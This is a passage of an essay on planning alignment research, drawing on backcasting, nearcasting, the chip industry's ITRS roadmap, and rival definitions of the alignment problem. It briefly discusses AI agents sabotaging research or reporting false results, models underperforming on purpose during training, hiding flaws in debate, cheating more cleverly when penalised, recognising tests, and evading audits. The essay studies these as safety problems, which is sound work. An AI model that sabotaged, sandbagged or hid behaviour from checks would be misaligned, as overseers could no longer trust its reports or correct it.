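| People who championed the vision | Two | Two | None |
| Main aim | Follow-up | Follow-up | Academic results and better methods |
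| What followed | A new research programme, and €5–10 million of company research and supply-chain work | A €5–10 million regional programme, and similar plans in other regions | Funding proposals, all unsuccessful |

All three projects produced a vision, an agenda for further work and participants who said they saw the problem differently afterwards. In the household project, participants had attended two workshops and contributed little else. They stopped when funders turned down their proposals for the next step, so the visions faded. In the other two, organisations had put in their own money and staff before the project ended.

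Participants in the household workshops had more say over the content than most participants in the other projects, where small, carefully chosen groups made the important decisions. Quist concluded that a project can have lasting effects without letting everyone shape the vision, and that giving a few key people influence may matter more.

The surviving visions changed as they spread. Regions that copied the land-use project kept its central idea of combining farming with nature, water management and recreation on the same land, but adapted the rest to local conditions.

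These are good clues, but three cases are too few to separate one cause from another. The household project had a tenth of the budget, no champion, no protection and three visions instead of one, and any of these might explain why it faded. Quist admits he could not rank the factors. He was also close to his subject, having worked on meat substitutes for the government programme and then run the household project. But he reported that his own project had little effect, which counts in his favour.

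It is also impossible to know what would have happened without backcasting. Vegetarian food was already gaining market share, and foreign companies were investing in meat substitutes for their own reasons. Even the two successes were still niche activities when Quist studied them, and the Ministry of Agriculture had stopped supporting meat substitutes, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

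Van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*, compared ten cases across three continents and concluded that planners undervalue the method. But people who use backcasting do most of the research on it, and comparing backcasting projects only with each other cannot show whether they did better than ordinary planning.

### Planning for AI that arrives soon

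Alignment planners who start from a successful outcome usually use a much shorter time horizon. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, called his version "nearcasting". It means answering questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

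Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, imagined a company called Magma that expects to build such a system within a year. Magma would train it with human feedback on many kinds of task. Karnofsky asked what the company could do with the methods it would have, and his answer had several parts:

- reward the model accurately, so that training does not teach it to fool the people who rate its answers
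- train it to behave well in situations unlike those it has met before
- make it hard for the model to hack its surroundings or manipulate people
- use AI systems to check one another
- test the model and assess the threat carefully at each stage before going further.

Nearcasting is partly backcasting, because it works toward a future Karnofsky wants, but under conditions he assumes whether he likes them or not. This makes the exercise much more concrete, because a researcher can ask whether a project would help Magma, his hypothetical AI company, this year. It also biases the exercise against theoretical work, which would be too slow to help Magma in time. Some details of Magma's plan are now out of date. Companies rely much more than the plan assumed on training with tasks that a computer can score, such as code that must pass tests. The parts about unfamiliar situations and AI systems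 checking one another have lasted better, since they don't depend on one way of training.

Karnofsky also suggested a way to compare lines of alignment research. Researchers would imagine the best case for each one, write down the experimental results it would produce, and work back to what they should see along the way. He knew of fewer than ten people who did this kind of comparison, and he admitted he could not easily describe even a hypothetical result that would convince him an AI system was safe.

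In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published a three-stage checklist of what his company, or one like it, would have to get right for superhuman AI to go well. In the first stage, before AI can do remote workers' jobs, the company has to keep up with the leading models, protect its own from theft, and prepare to pause if needed. It also has to align the first human-level systems reasonably well, and make them harmless even if the alignment is imperfect. In the second stage, those systems do much of the remaining safety research. Bowman lists no tasks for the third stage, when AI is broadly superhuman, because he hopes the company will have none left.

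Working backward gives the company a much smaller target for now. If AI systems are going to do most of the research on aligning superhuman AI, today's researchers only have to make the first human-level systems trustworthy enough for that job. They might be able to do this with methods that would fail on anything smarter. But the smaller target is the wrong one if nobody can tell good AI-written safety research from research that merely looks good. The checklist also assumes that a safety-minded company should stay near the front of the AI race, and some people in the field think this makes the race worse.

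### Turning gaps in an argument into research problems

Bowman's list is mostly a set of goals. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute worked back from something more exact, the argument a company would have to make that its AI is safe. They sketched this argument, called a safety case, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

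The sketch relies on a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who may know much less than they do. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The researchers broke the case into four claims, none of which anybody can fully support yet, and each missing piece becomes a topic for research. In simplified form:

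| Claim in the safety case | What could make it false | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | It could hold back during training, so that training never changes it | Find ways to make a model try every strategy, or to notice when it doesn't |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | It could hide an error in an argument too long for its opponent to search, or exploit mistakes that judges make regularly | Design rules under which such arguments lose, and measure how judges go wrong |
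| The agent stays honest once it is in use | Its work could differ from its training | Work out how much continued training would keep it honest |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | A single lie could do irreversible damage | Identify the jobs in which no single error is disastrous |

This is a better use of a safety case than treating it as general inspiration for basic research, because each project supports a specific part of the argument. A mathematician can work on the rules of debate without knowing anything about company security, and a psychologist can study the judges. The last claim also lets planners restrict the agent to jobs where occasional lies do little harm if they can't make it honest enough.

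But the table only includes gaps that somebody has noticed. Writers who start from the conclusion "this system is safe" are also tempted to accept weak steps, particularly if they work for the company that wants to use the system. The usual remedy is to have other people attack the argument, much as attackers tested DARPA's verified helicopter.

### One example, four steps back

Suppose the desired end state is that a company can hand safety research to AI agents and trust the results. Working backward along one line of the debate argument might go like this:

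- Step 4, just before the end state. The company has to show that its own agent is honest in the work it will actually do. For that, it needs a training method that is known to produce honesty.
- Step 3. Researchers have to train a large model by debate and show that it becomes more honest, including on questions its judges cannot answer alone. For that, they need rules that a clever liar can't beat.
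- Step 2. Theorists and experimenters have to find rules under which a false argument loses even when its flaw is hard to find. For that, they need a way to tell whether a set of rules works.
- Step 1, which a team could start now. The team collects questions whose answers it knows but the judges don't, trains models to argue for wrong answers, and counts how often the judges believe them.

Each step could lose its point before a team reaches it. New models might recognise the test questions. A different training method might produce honest agents without debate, or companies might train agents in a way that leaves no room for it. Suppose that each of the four steps independently has a 70 percent chance of staying relevant. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, compared with 49 percent for a chain of two steps. The 70 percent figure is invented,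 but it shows how quickly a plan becomes unlikely to hold as steps are added, even if each step is sensible on its own. A team that followed the plan without revising it would complete fewer than two steps, on average, before reaching one that no longer mattered.

Planning again after each step is usually better than choosing a shorter chain, which mostly leads to a more modest goal. If a step no longer helps reach the end state, the team looks for another route there. If it finds one half the time, each link's chance of holding rises from 70 to 85 percent (the original 70 plus half of the remaining 30), and the four-step chain has about a 52 percent chance. Even when the team finds no other route, it stops early and avoids work on the remaining steps.

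Re-planning also changes which first step is best. In a fixed plan, a first step matters only for what it contributes to the next one, but if the plan may change, it is better to favour first steps that several routes share. Even if debate fails, the collection of questions and trained liars would help anyone who wants to know when people believe a persuasive AI. A proof that applies to only one set of debate rules would be wasted if those rules were dropped.

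The 24 percent figure also assumes that the steps are independent, but one event, such as a change in how companies train models, could ruin all four. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would have a 70 percent chance of success. But a failure would leave the team with little to build on, and they would need a new plan rather than one new step. The Safeguarded AI programme fell between these two cases, since faster AI progress ended its machine-learning work but left its mathematical tools useful.

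Climate planners have built re-planning into backcasting. *Envisioning robust climate change adaptation futures for coastal regions* combines backcasting with adaptive management, so planners use the vision as a direction and adjust their route as they act and watch the results. The paper compares cases from South Africa, the Mississippi estuary and the Dutch coast.

### Rival end states and moving deadlines

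Backcasting needs an end state, and people in AI safety want different ones. Bowman starts from a careful company that builds superhuman AI. Dalrymple's original plan had powerful systems working behind gatekeepers that check their proofs. Some governance researchers want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and would prioritize research that makes this possible. Progress towards one of these end states could set back another. For example, someone who wants a halt may see a convincing safety case as an excuse to continue.

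The Dutch record partly supports this worry, because the only project with three visions was the one that faded. But the workshops that led to the land-use project had also produced three other visions. The programme gave each of these its own project and participants, and the land-use project still lasted. So rival visions may be fine in a field as long as each has a group willing to fund and pursue it, but asking one committee to plan for all of them is probably a mistake.

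Planners can also look for steps that several end states need. A reliable way to catch a model lying would help Bowman's company decide when to trust its AI researchers and help a government decide whether a halt was necessary. Kok et al. (2011) did something related for Europe's rivers and lakes, combining backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which describe several ways the world might develop. A step that makes sense in all of those scenarios is a safer place to start. This approach is limited because the steps everybody wants may need the least planning, while the hardest choices are about steps that only one side wants.

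Deadlines cause a different problem. A plan that assumes AI arrives in two years has little room for new theory, while one that assumes fifteen years has plenty. A team whose estimate changes every few months may spend its time switching between the two. One response is to write a plan for each date and begin with the work that appears in both. Another is for a funder to assign some teams the short deadline and others the long one, and to keep those assignments when new models come out.

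The second reply matters most for slow work, because re-planning has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. A theorist who has to justify the next step every six months will choose steps that can be finished in that time. The Dutch projects that lasted kept a stable central idea and adjusted the details around it. An alignment funder could do the same by reviewing the route often and the end state rarely.

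## Could alignment have a roadmap like the semiconductor industry's?

For more than twenty years, rival chip companies published a shared list of what their industry had to achieve in each of the next fifteen years, and marked the parts that nobody knew how to do. They kept the same goal and revised the route every year or two, much like the Dutch backcasting projects that lasted. This worked because the industry had a number that everyone could measure, and companies would lose money if the industry fell short. Alignment researchers could copy the format fairly easily, but they would have more trouble recreating those conditions.

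### How the chip roadmap worked

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, organised the first roadmap in 1992 and revised it in 1994 and 1997. By then the industry had factories and suppliers all over the world, so in 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Together they produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. The 2001 edition involved 839 experts, and the 2005 edition involved 1,288. A little over half came from chipmakers, and most of the rest came from suppliers, universities and research institutes.

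The semiconductor roadmap aimed to keep up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth had cut the cost of each component by 25 to 29 percent a year. A central committee first drew up a table of the main targets for the next fifteen years. It based them partly on the historical rate of improvement, because working groups left to themselves tended to be too conservative. In 2005, fifteen of these groups covered subjects such as lithography (printing patterns on silicon with light), packaging and testing. Each worked out what its part of the process would have to do to meet the committee's targets.

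The best-known row gave the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next. Here is that row from the 2005 edition, in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with some years left out.

| Year of production | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch of memory chips | 80 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 | 14 |

Shrinking lines from 80 to 14 nanometres fits about 33 times as many components in the same area, which works out to roughly one doubling every three years. For the roadmap's dates, a technology counted as in production once one company was making chips with it and a second had followed within three months. The groups linked many of their own rows to the half-pitch row or to a few others like it. If the committee moved the half-pitch forward by a year, the rows linked to it moved too by default.

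Colours in the tables showed how confident the experts were. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant that they knew of one but had to develop it, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what was required. A further marking covered temporary workarounds. Engineers called the red part the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng (2002), who had chaired the design group for the 2001 edition, defined a red brick in *ITRS-2001 Overview* as a requirement with no known solution, or alternatively as something that needs billions of dollars of research. The 1999 edition included a warning that the wall might block progress by 2005. By 2001 the industry was moving faster than forecast and expected to reach the wall as early as 2003.

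The groups could also negotiate with one another. In 2005, the lithography group reported that no technique under development could control the width of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, to within 4 nanometres. The design group simulated circuits and found the circuits would tolerate a variation of 12 percent instead of the usual 10. The lithography group relaxed its requirement to match, which made the problem easier but didn't solve it.

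The roadmap's editors tried not to favor particular solutions. They listed possible solutions only as examples and said they hoped readers would come up with others. They also assigned a separate working group to study devices that might one day replace the standard transistor.

### Why competitors took part

Chipmakers depended on the same suppliers. A company can't use a machine that prints finer patterns until somebody also sells the masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools that go with it. The roadmap gave suppliers a date to work toward. They had to deliver trial versions two to three years before production started, and they needed some assurance that several customers would want the same thing at about the same time.

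Early research had also become too expensive for one company. According to the 2001 edition, a single firm would struggle to keep improving the existing type of transistor while also looking for its replacement. The companies therefore shared research on problems still far from a product and kept competing on designs and factories.

The roadmap also helped by giving companies a shared measure. They compared themselves with it and with one another, and the 2005 edition acknowledged that its targets had to some extent become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But participating companies did not commit to meeting the targets, and the edition warned readers not to cite its figures in legal disputes.

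Some evidence on how this kind of cooperation affects research spending comes from SEMATECH, a research consortium whose staff later helped run the ITRS. Fourteen leading American chip companies founded it in 1987 because they were losing market share, and the US government contributed $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH committed its members to spend more on research that would help the whole industry, or let them spend less by sharing work that each would otherwise have done alone.

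Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies from 1971 to 1993. Members' research spending fell slightly as a share of their sales, though the result was only marginally significant, according to the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited*. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were mostly saving money by avoiding duplicate research. This weakens the case for subsidizing SEMATECH, because companies that save money by cooperating have good reason to pay for it themselves.

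The government's auditors had been more positive. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* quotes their 1992 conclusion that SEMATECH had shown such a consortium could help improve an American industry's technological position. Both findings could be true, since Irwin and Klenow measured how much companies spent, while the auditors judged what the industry got for it. The members were also leading companies, so a small difference between them and nonmembers could have causes other than membership.

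The same effect would be more worrying in alignment. A chipmaker that stopped duplicating research still had reason to make better chips, because its customers wanted them. An AI company that joined a safety consortium might cut its own safety research by as much as the consortium added. A government funding the consortium could guard against this by requiring members to maintain their own safety spending.

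### What the roadmap got wrong

The 2005 edition is old enough to check against what happened.

| | What the 2005 edition expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch in 2015 | 25 nanometres for both memory chips and processors | 24 and 26 nanometres |
| Processor clock speed in 2015 | 33 gigahertz | Around 4 gigahertz for a fast desktop chip |
| Printing the 32 and 22 nanometre generations, due in 2013 and 2016 | Most probably with extreme ultraviolet light | Extreme ultraviolet reached volume production in 2019 |
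| Diameter of the silicon wafers that chips are cut from | 450 millimetres from 2012 | Still 300 millimetres |

The last edition, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015), gives the half-pitch figures for 2015. The ten-year forecast was remarkably accurate, to within one nanometre, though the industry had spent those ten years trying to meet it.

The semiconductor roadmap's forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, were precise but weak. The 2005 edition assumed that transistors would take about 15 percent less time to switch each year, making clocks about 17 percent faster each year. At that rate, clock speed would reach 73 gigahertz in 2020. Although Kahng was already teaching in 2002 that chips could not keep doubling their speed with each generation, the 2005 edition raised the forecast for 2016 from 29 to 40 gigahertz. Faster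 chips became too hot, so companies put several processors on one chip instead.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can print finer lines. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that all of today's most advanced AI chips depend on it. Research on EUV began in the mid-1980s (Yen, *EUV lithography*), and it was on industry roadmaps from 2001 (IRDS, 2020). While waiting for it, chipmakers printed each layer in two or four passes with the older light. The delay did less damage than it might have, because the roadmap's main targets were for line width and left the choice of machine open.

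The plan for larger wafers went worse. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so a factory could make far more chips at once. The committee took the 2012 date from an economic model and adopted it partly to make the working groups focus on the problem. But wafer specialists wrote in the same edition that the industry was already several years behind. They estimated that the change would cost at least several tens of billions of dollars and said that chipmakers would have to help their suppliers pay for it. The industry gave up on the change in the mid-2010s, with no agreement on how to divide the cost and no company responsible for meeting the date.

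By 2005 the shared measure was also starting to fail. For years, engineers had described each generation of chips by a single number, the memory half-pitch. Then memory chips, processors and the flash memory used in cameras began to shrink at different rates, and the roadmap's 2005 edition dropped it. Kahng had compared the roadmap to a car whose drivers "looked mostly in the rear-view mirror" while the passengers wanted to go to different places.

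The ITRS ended with the 2015 edition. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), covers complete computing systems as well as the chips inside them, because smaller components no longer guarantee a better product. Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* describes the IRDS as a set of predictions meant to simplify coordination among universities, manufacturers and suppliers.

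### What alignment has so far

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the most widely endorsed list of research topics. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to it after a conference in Singapore in April 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. It groups research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. Singapore's AI safety institute calls it a living document, so it may become more specific. For now, researchers can use it to see which topics other experts consider important, but it doesn't specify what results would be good enough or when they are needed.

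The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to rank such topics. For its *Expert Survey* (2025), it asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, and multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 25. Each specialist rated only some of the areas, so a few opinions could move an area up or down the list. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas were about testing for dangerous capabilities. All the areas about interactions between AI systems were in the top 30.

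Multiplying the ratings pushes hard problems down the list. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, so it ranks below one that scores 4 and 3, which gets 12. Eight areas, including protecting a model's weights from theft, came out as highly important but not tractable in two years with $10 million. On a chip roadmap these would have been the red cells, which the working groups highlighted because they most needed a breakthrough. IAPS's *Expert Survey* lists them separately and recommends larger investments in them. A funder with $10 million to spend this year should probably follow the ranking, but a field planning for a decade should start with these eight areas.

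| | Dates | Measures | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS | A figure for every year, about fifteen years ahead | Physical quantities such as half-pitch | Working groups for the tables, but nobody had to meet the targets |
| Singapore Consensus | None | None | None |
| IAPS survey | Two years, as an assumption about funding | Experts' ratings of importance and tractability | None, though it suggests government funders |

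DARPA's AI Forge has deadlines and named teams, but it is organized around questions, while the ITRS set numerical targets. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, also publish safety roadmaps for their own work. Nobody seems to have published a dated roadmap for the whole field in 2026.

### A sample row

An alignment roadmap would need a metric to serve the purpose that half-pitch served in the semiconductor roadmap. A measure of AI capability is the obvious candidate, because the safety evidence a company needs depends on what its AI can do. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a horizon of 16 hours (two working days) becomes 128 hours (a little over three working weeks) in a year.

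The safety requirement in this example is the share of planted sabotage that a company's checks are allowed to miss. If the damage from one missed act grows in proportion to how long the AI works on its own, the share missed has to halve each time that time doubles to keep the expected damage the same. The 10 percent starting point and the assumption about damage are both invented.

| Length of task AI completes half the time | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours | 128 hours |
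|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months after the first column | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Planted sabotage the checks may miss | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Evidence that must exist by then | Results from tests on two-day tasks | Results from tests that an outside group set, on models trained to hide | Results on sabotage spread over many steps that each look harmless | Reasons to think the checks also catch sabotage by models with goals that nobody planted |

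Most of this row would be red today. In the hidden-behaviour audits, the best automated auditor failed in 42 percent of its runs. The comparison is loose, because the auditor was looking for hidden habits rather than sabotage.

The months in the second row are the least reliable part of the table. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days from data since 2024 and about 196 days from data since 2019. The fourth column would arrive nine months after the first at the faster rate and nineteen months after it at the slower one. The requirements should therefore depend on capability, with the dates listed underneath as estimates. If a new model arrived early, the safety requirements would come due earlier too, as the linked rows did in the ITRS.

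A team can use even a rough row like this one to decide what to work on. If a project takes a year, its methods will be used on AI three columns to the right of the AI its researchers started with. Chip suppliers had to plan two to three years ahead. At a four-month doubling time, two years is six doublings, so safety researchers with the same lead time would be preparing now for AI that can do a thousand hours of work, or about half a working year.

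The row also shows how quickly the work of testing grows. To be about 95 percent confident that checks miss fewer than 10 percent of cases, a team needs roughly 30 cases of planted sabotage with no misses. To show that they miss fewer than 1.25 percent, it needs about 240. If one skilled person has to try each task once to establish how long it takes, 30 tasks of 16 hours need 480 hours, while 240 tasks of 128 hours need nearly 31,000, or about 16 years of full-time work. Teams could do much less work by planting several kinds of sabotage in the same task, or by estimating some task lengths without a full attempt, but they would still need many more long tasks than anybody has now.

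The top row has the same problem. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had just given Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an estimate of "at least 16 hours". If the four-month trend has held since then, the best systems are already past the second column, but nobody can confirm it. The equivalent in chipmaking would be agreeing to halve the width of every line without a microscope that could see the new lines.

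### Who would act on a red cell?

A red cell on the chip roadmap threatened every company that helped write it. If nobody found a way to print finer lines, chips would stop improving and sales would suffer, so the companies needed little persuading to pay for research. A red cell in the sample row wouldn't stop the AI from getting better at long tasks, even if nobody could catch it sabotaging them, and a company that waited for the safety research might lose customers to one that didn't. So a roadmap, like an alignment megaproject, would need a regulator or similar body to make companies act on it.

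The ITRS working groups tended to ask for too little progress, and the committee corrected this by starting from market demand. AI companies that wrote their own safety rows would also have a reason to choose figures they could already meet, but market demand would not correct this. Outside experts should therefore set the requirements, with the companies advising on what is technically possible.

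Another risk is that companies would race to beat the top row, as chipmakers did with their roadmap. The 1994 American edition projected that line widths would shrink by 30 percent every three years, and the industry did it every two. A published schedule of AI capabilities could push companies similarly. The extra harm is probably small, though, because companies already compete on the results METR publishes.

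Test builders have the most to gain at the start. Like the chip industry's equipment suppliers, they need to know a year or more in advance what their customers will have to measure. Chip engineers sometimes lacked measurements too. The 2005 edition of the ITRS lists stray particles near the edge of a wafer's back surface as a problem nobody could measure, and the ITRS had a working group for such problems. An alignment roadmap could also start with a missing measurement, using one red row for measuring performance on tasks longer than 16 hours, a date for each column, and the name of an organisation that has agreed to build the tasks.

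## Does goal-directed planning need a better-defined target than alignment has?

The chip roadmap could cover fifteen years because its writers had a number to improve. It never described a finished chip, and nobody had to agree on where the improvement should end. Apollo had a clear end point, but no single number measured how close NASA was to it. People who say that nobody can plan alignment research because it has no target may mean that it lacks an end point, a number, or something else, and planning methods differ in which of these they need.

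### Three meanings of "target"

A definition of final success describes what will be true when the work is done, such as astronauts landing on the Moon and coming back alive. A measure of progress shows whether one result is better than another, as the cost of storing a kilowatt-hour does for batteries. A failure test only shows that something has gone wrong. A blood test for lead can show that a child needs help, but it doesn't define health, since a child who passes it may be ill with something else.

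The table gives a judgement of which of these each framework needs, based on how people have used it.

| | Definition of final success | Measure of progress | Failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-inspired basic research | No | No | Helpful, as Pasteur's spoiled vats were |
| Heilmeier questions | Yes, for the programme | Helpful for the mid-term exam | Yes, because a proposer must be able to fail the exams |
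| ARPA model | Yes, for the programme but not the whole field | Yes, because managers need measurable sub-goals | Yes, to decide which projects to cancel |
| Mission-oriented research | Yes | Helpful | Yes, to choose between rival approaches |
| Backcasting | Yes, though planners can revise it | No | Yes, to notice when a step no longer helps |
| Technology roadmap | No | Yes | The measure doubles as one |

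The lack of an agreed definition of success is a serious problem for an alignment megaproject and a minor one for an alignment roadmap. A definition alone is not enough. The War on Cancer had a goal that everybody understood, but its planners could not tell which research was bringing a cure closer. Planners who start from a feared failure need to define the least, since they can begin with just a test for that failure.

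### The case that alignment has no usable target

The classic argument that some problems cannot have a target comes from the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, like a chess puzzle. They had social policy in mind. If poverty is a lack of income, the government should send people money; if it is a lack of skills, train them; if it comes from a weak local economy, attract employers. Each way of stating the problem already contains a solution, so planners can't agree on the problem first and look for answers later.

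Wicked problems also have no natural stopping point, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. They can't experiment freely either, since a city cannot easily undo a motorway it built as a test. Rittel and Webber thought that, because people want different things, no policy could be "meaningfully correct or false".

Alignment looks wicked in several of these ways. A researcher who fears hidden goals will try to detect them, one who fears badly written instructions will try to write better ones, and one who fears competition between companies may prefer a treaty. Researchers disagree so much about which danger is likely that some consider others' main projects useless or even harmful. It is also unclear whose wishes an AI should follow, since people disagree about abortion, free speech and much else. There may be no second attempt if the first failure of a very capable system is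 a catastrophe. Paul Christiano has argued that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late.

Rittel and Webber's argument is most convincing on whose values an AI should serve. It is much weaker on whether a model told the truth about which files it deleted, because that question has a correct answer that somebody can look up. Defining alignment as doing what developers and users intend makes more of the field's problems tame, in Rittel and Webber's sense. But that definition leaves open whether those intentions are good and what a model should do when a developer and a user want different things.

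Many researchers make a related point by calling alignment "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in the 1960s that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of shared examples that show researchers which questions to ask and what counts as an answer. Before Newton, people who studied light belonged to rival schools, each with its own theory and favourite observations. Researchers who apply the label to alignment mean that the field has no consensus on how to tackle the problem, or even on which parts of it matter most. If they are right, a planner who works backward from the goal of alignment is working backward from one school's idea of that goal.

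### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson offered a more practical test in *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccines with methods of teaching children to read, both of which researchers have studied extensively. Vaccines have greatly reduced disease, but Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had improved, even over a century. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the three rules they drew from the contrast.

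One rule is that the technology must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". How well a reading method works also depends on the teacher, the school and the child. Alignment partly meets this rule, because a company can copy a trained model exactly, along with any good behaviour. But nobody knows quite why a given kind of training removes a bad behaviour, and sometimes the training fails, as when models penalised for cheating learn to cheat more cleverly.

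Another rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by criteria that few of them dispute. Early vaccinators didn't know why their method worked, but they could see who fell ill. Vaccines have faced opposition from the start, but it hasn't stopped them, partly because their effectiveness is hard to argue with. Clear results also let doctors, parents, insurers and regulators work together without much central direction.

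Alignment has agreed criteria for only some failures. If a model explains how to build a bomb because somebody phrased the request as a story, nearly everyone will agree that it failed. But a model that passes a safety test may be safe or may have recognised that it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

The remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. For vaccination, that core is the vaccine, which people first developed more than two centuries ago through trial and folk wisdom, without basic research. Alignment arguably has a core too. Most companies train a model on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that people or other programs score highly, and a lot of alignment research improves part of this procedure. Critics suspect that the procedure teaches models to please whoever is scoring them. If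 so, improving it might only make the problem harder to see.

So the rules favour work on failures of current models that people can already recognise. Alignment of much more capable systems does poorly on the rule about clear criteria and arguably no better than middling on the other two. For such problems, Sarewitz and Nelson advised funders not to expect or advertise quick success. They wanted the research described as a way to create fundamental knowledge and explore new approaches, with a significant chance of failure. OpenAI's promise to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence in four years was contrary to this advice.

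The rules are only a rough guide, though. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules does not guarantee progress and that progress can happen without them. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory to draw on or a standard device to improve, and his first results were partly luck. Almudi and colleagues suggest using the rules to eliminate unpromising routes, then funding several of the remaining ones in parallel.

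In Almudi and colleagues' formal version, experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, and a function combines the scores. The combined score must be zero if any one score is zero. Multiplying the scores meets this requirement, and it gives a technology with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 a combined score of only 0.064. Volta's battery might well have scored zero, so this method could rule out a valuable technology. A low score for alignment is therefore a good reason to expect slow and uneven progress, but a poor reason to give up on it.

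### Attempts to state the target

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, suspects that people often don't know what they mean by the problem, so he proposes a definition for the case of superintelligent AI. On his account, people have solved the alignment problem if they have all of the following:

- Safety: they have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
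- Benefits: they could get most of the good that superintelligent AI can do, whether or not they choose to.
- Creation: they have built superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

Only a loss of control counts as failure. People can also avoid the problem by not building such agents, or handle it by building them but using them only for some tasks, such as mathematics. In either case, they may get most of the benefits, for instance from AI with narrower abilities.

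Carlsmith deliberately doesn't require a solution to guarantee safety forever or at every level of capability, to use a method that can compete with those of the most reckless developers, or to produce AI that fully shares human values. He leaves these out because people who had solved his version of the problem would have safe, superintelligent help with the rest. A planner who accepted his definition would probably rank work on AIs that accept correction and help keep their successors safe above attempts to specify human values completely.

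His definition weakens the argument from wickedness because it doesn't require people to agree on what a good society is. Most people would recognise the outcome he wants to avoid, since it typically involves violence, coercion or blatant manipulation. Some cases are hard, such as a written rule that implies an AI should lie in a situation its writers never imagined, but he thinks preventing the flagrant cases would solve most of the problem.

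But Carlsmith gives planners only a definition of final success. As he points out, humanity already meets his Safety condition because nobody has built superintelligent agents, so meeting it is little evidence of how hard the rest will be. Elicitation is hard to check because he defines it as the performance an AI would give if it were trying its best, and a model that deliberately underperforms hides that performance. He also accepts that somebody could solve the problem in his sense and still see a rival's AI cause a loss of control soon afterwards.

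Other researchers reject the idea that the field is waiting for a paradigm. One alignment researcher complained of hearing the field called pre-paradigmatic almost only in the online forums of the rationalist community and of effective altruism, a closely related movement that funds much of the field. This researcher said that plenty of people choose a framework and design a safety mechanism within it, but attract less attention than people who announce tentative first steps. Funders who say they want pre-paradigmatic work also give grantees a reason never to leave that stage. And anyone who thinks all existing approaches are fundamentally flawed has an excuse not to read about them or consider the policies they imply.

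The warning about incentives is good, but the rest of the argument is less persuasive, because the same researcher accepted that each group has its own paradigm, which is close to what Kuhn meant by rival schools. A school can still plan, as the British researchers did when they worked back from a safety case based on debate, but it can't expect the others to share its plan.

### How cryptographers defined secure encryption

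A field can also define its target after work has started. Ronald Rivest and his colleagues invented the encryption method RSA in 1977, before anyone had a satisfactory definition of security for such systems. People mostly judged a method by whether anyone had broken it.

This missed a serious weakness. In RSA's original form, anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, and the same message always produces the same result. If an eavesdropper knows that a broker's message is either "buy" or "sell", she can read it without breaking the encryption by encrypting both words herself and checking which one matches.

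Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali came to this problem through a puzzle called mental poker, in which people play cards at a distance without trusting one another. An earlier method for dealing the cards leaked some information about them. In 1982 they proposed a definition of security that also ruled out partial leaks. An eavesdropper with realistic computing power who sees the encrypted message should learn nothing about its content that she couldn't have worked out without seeing it.

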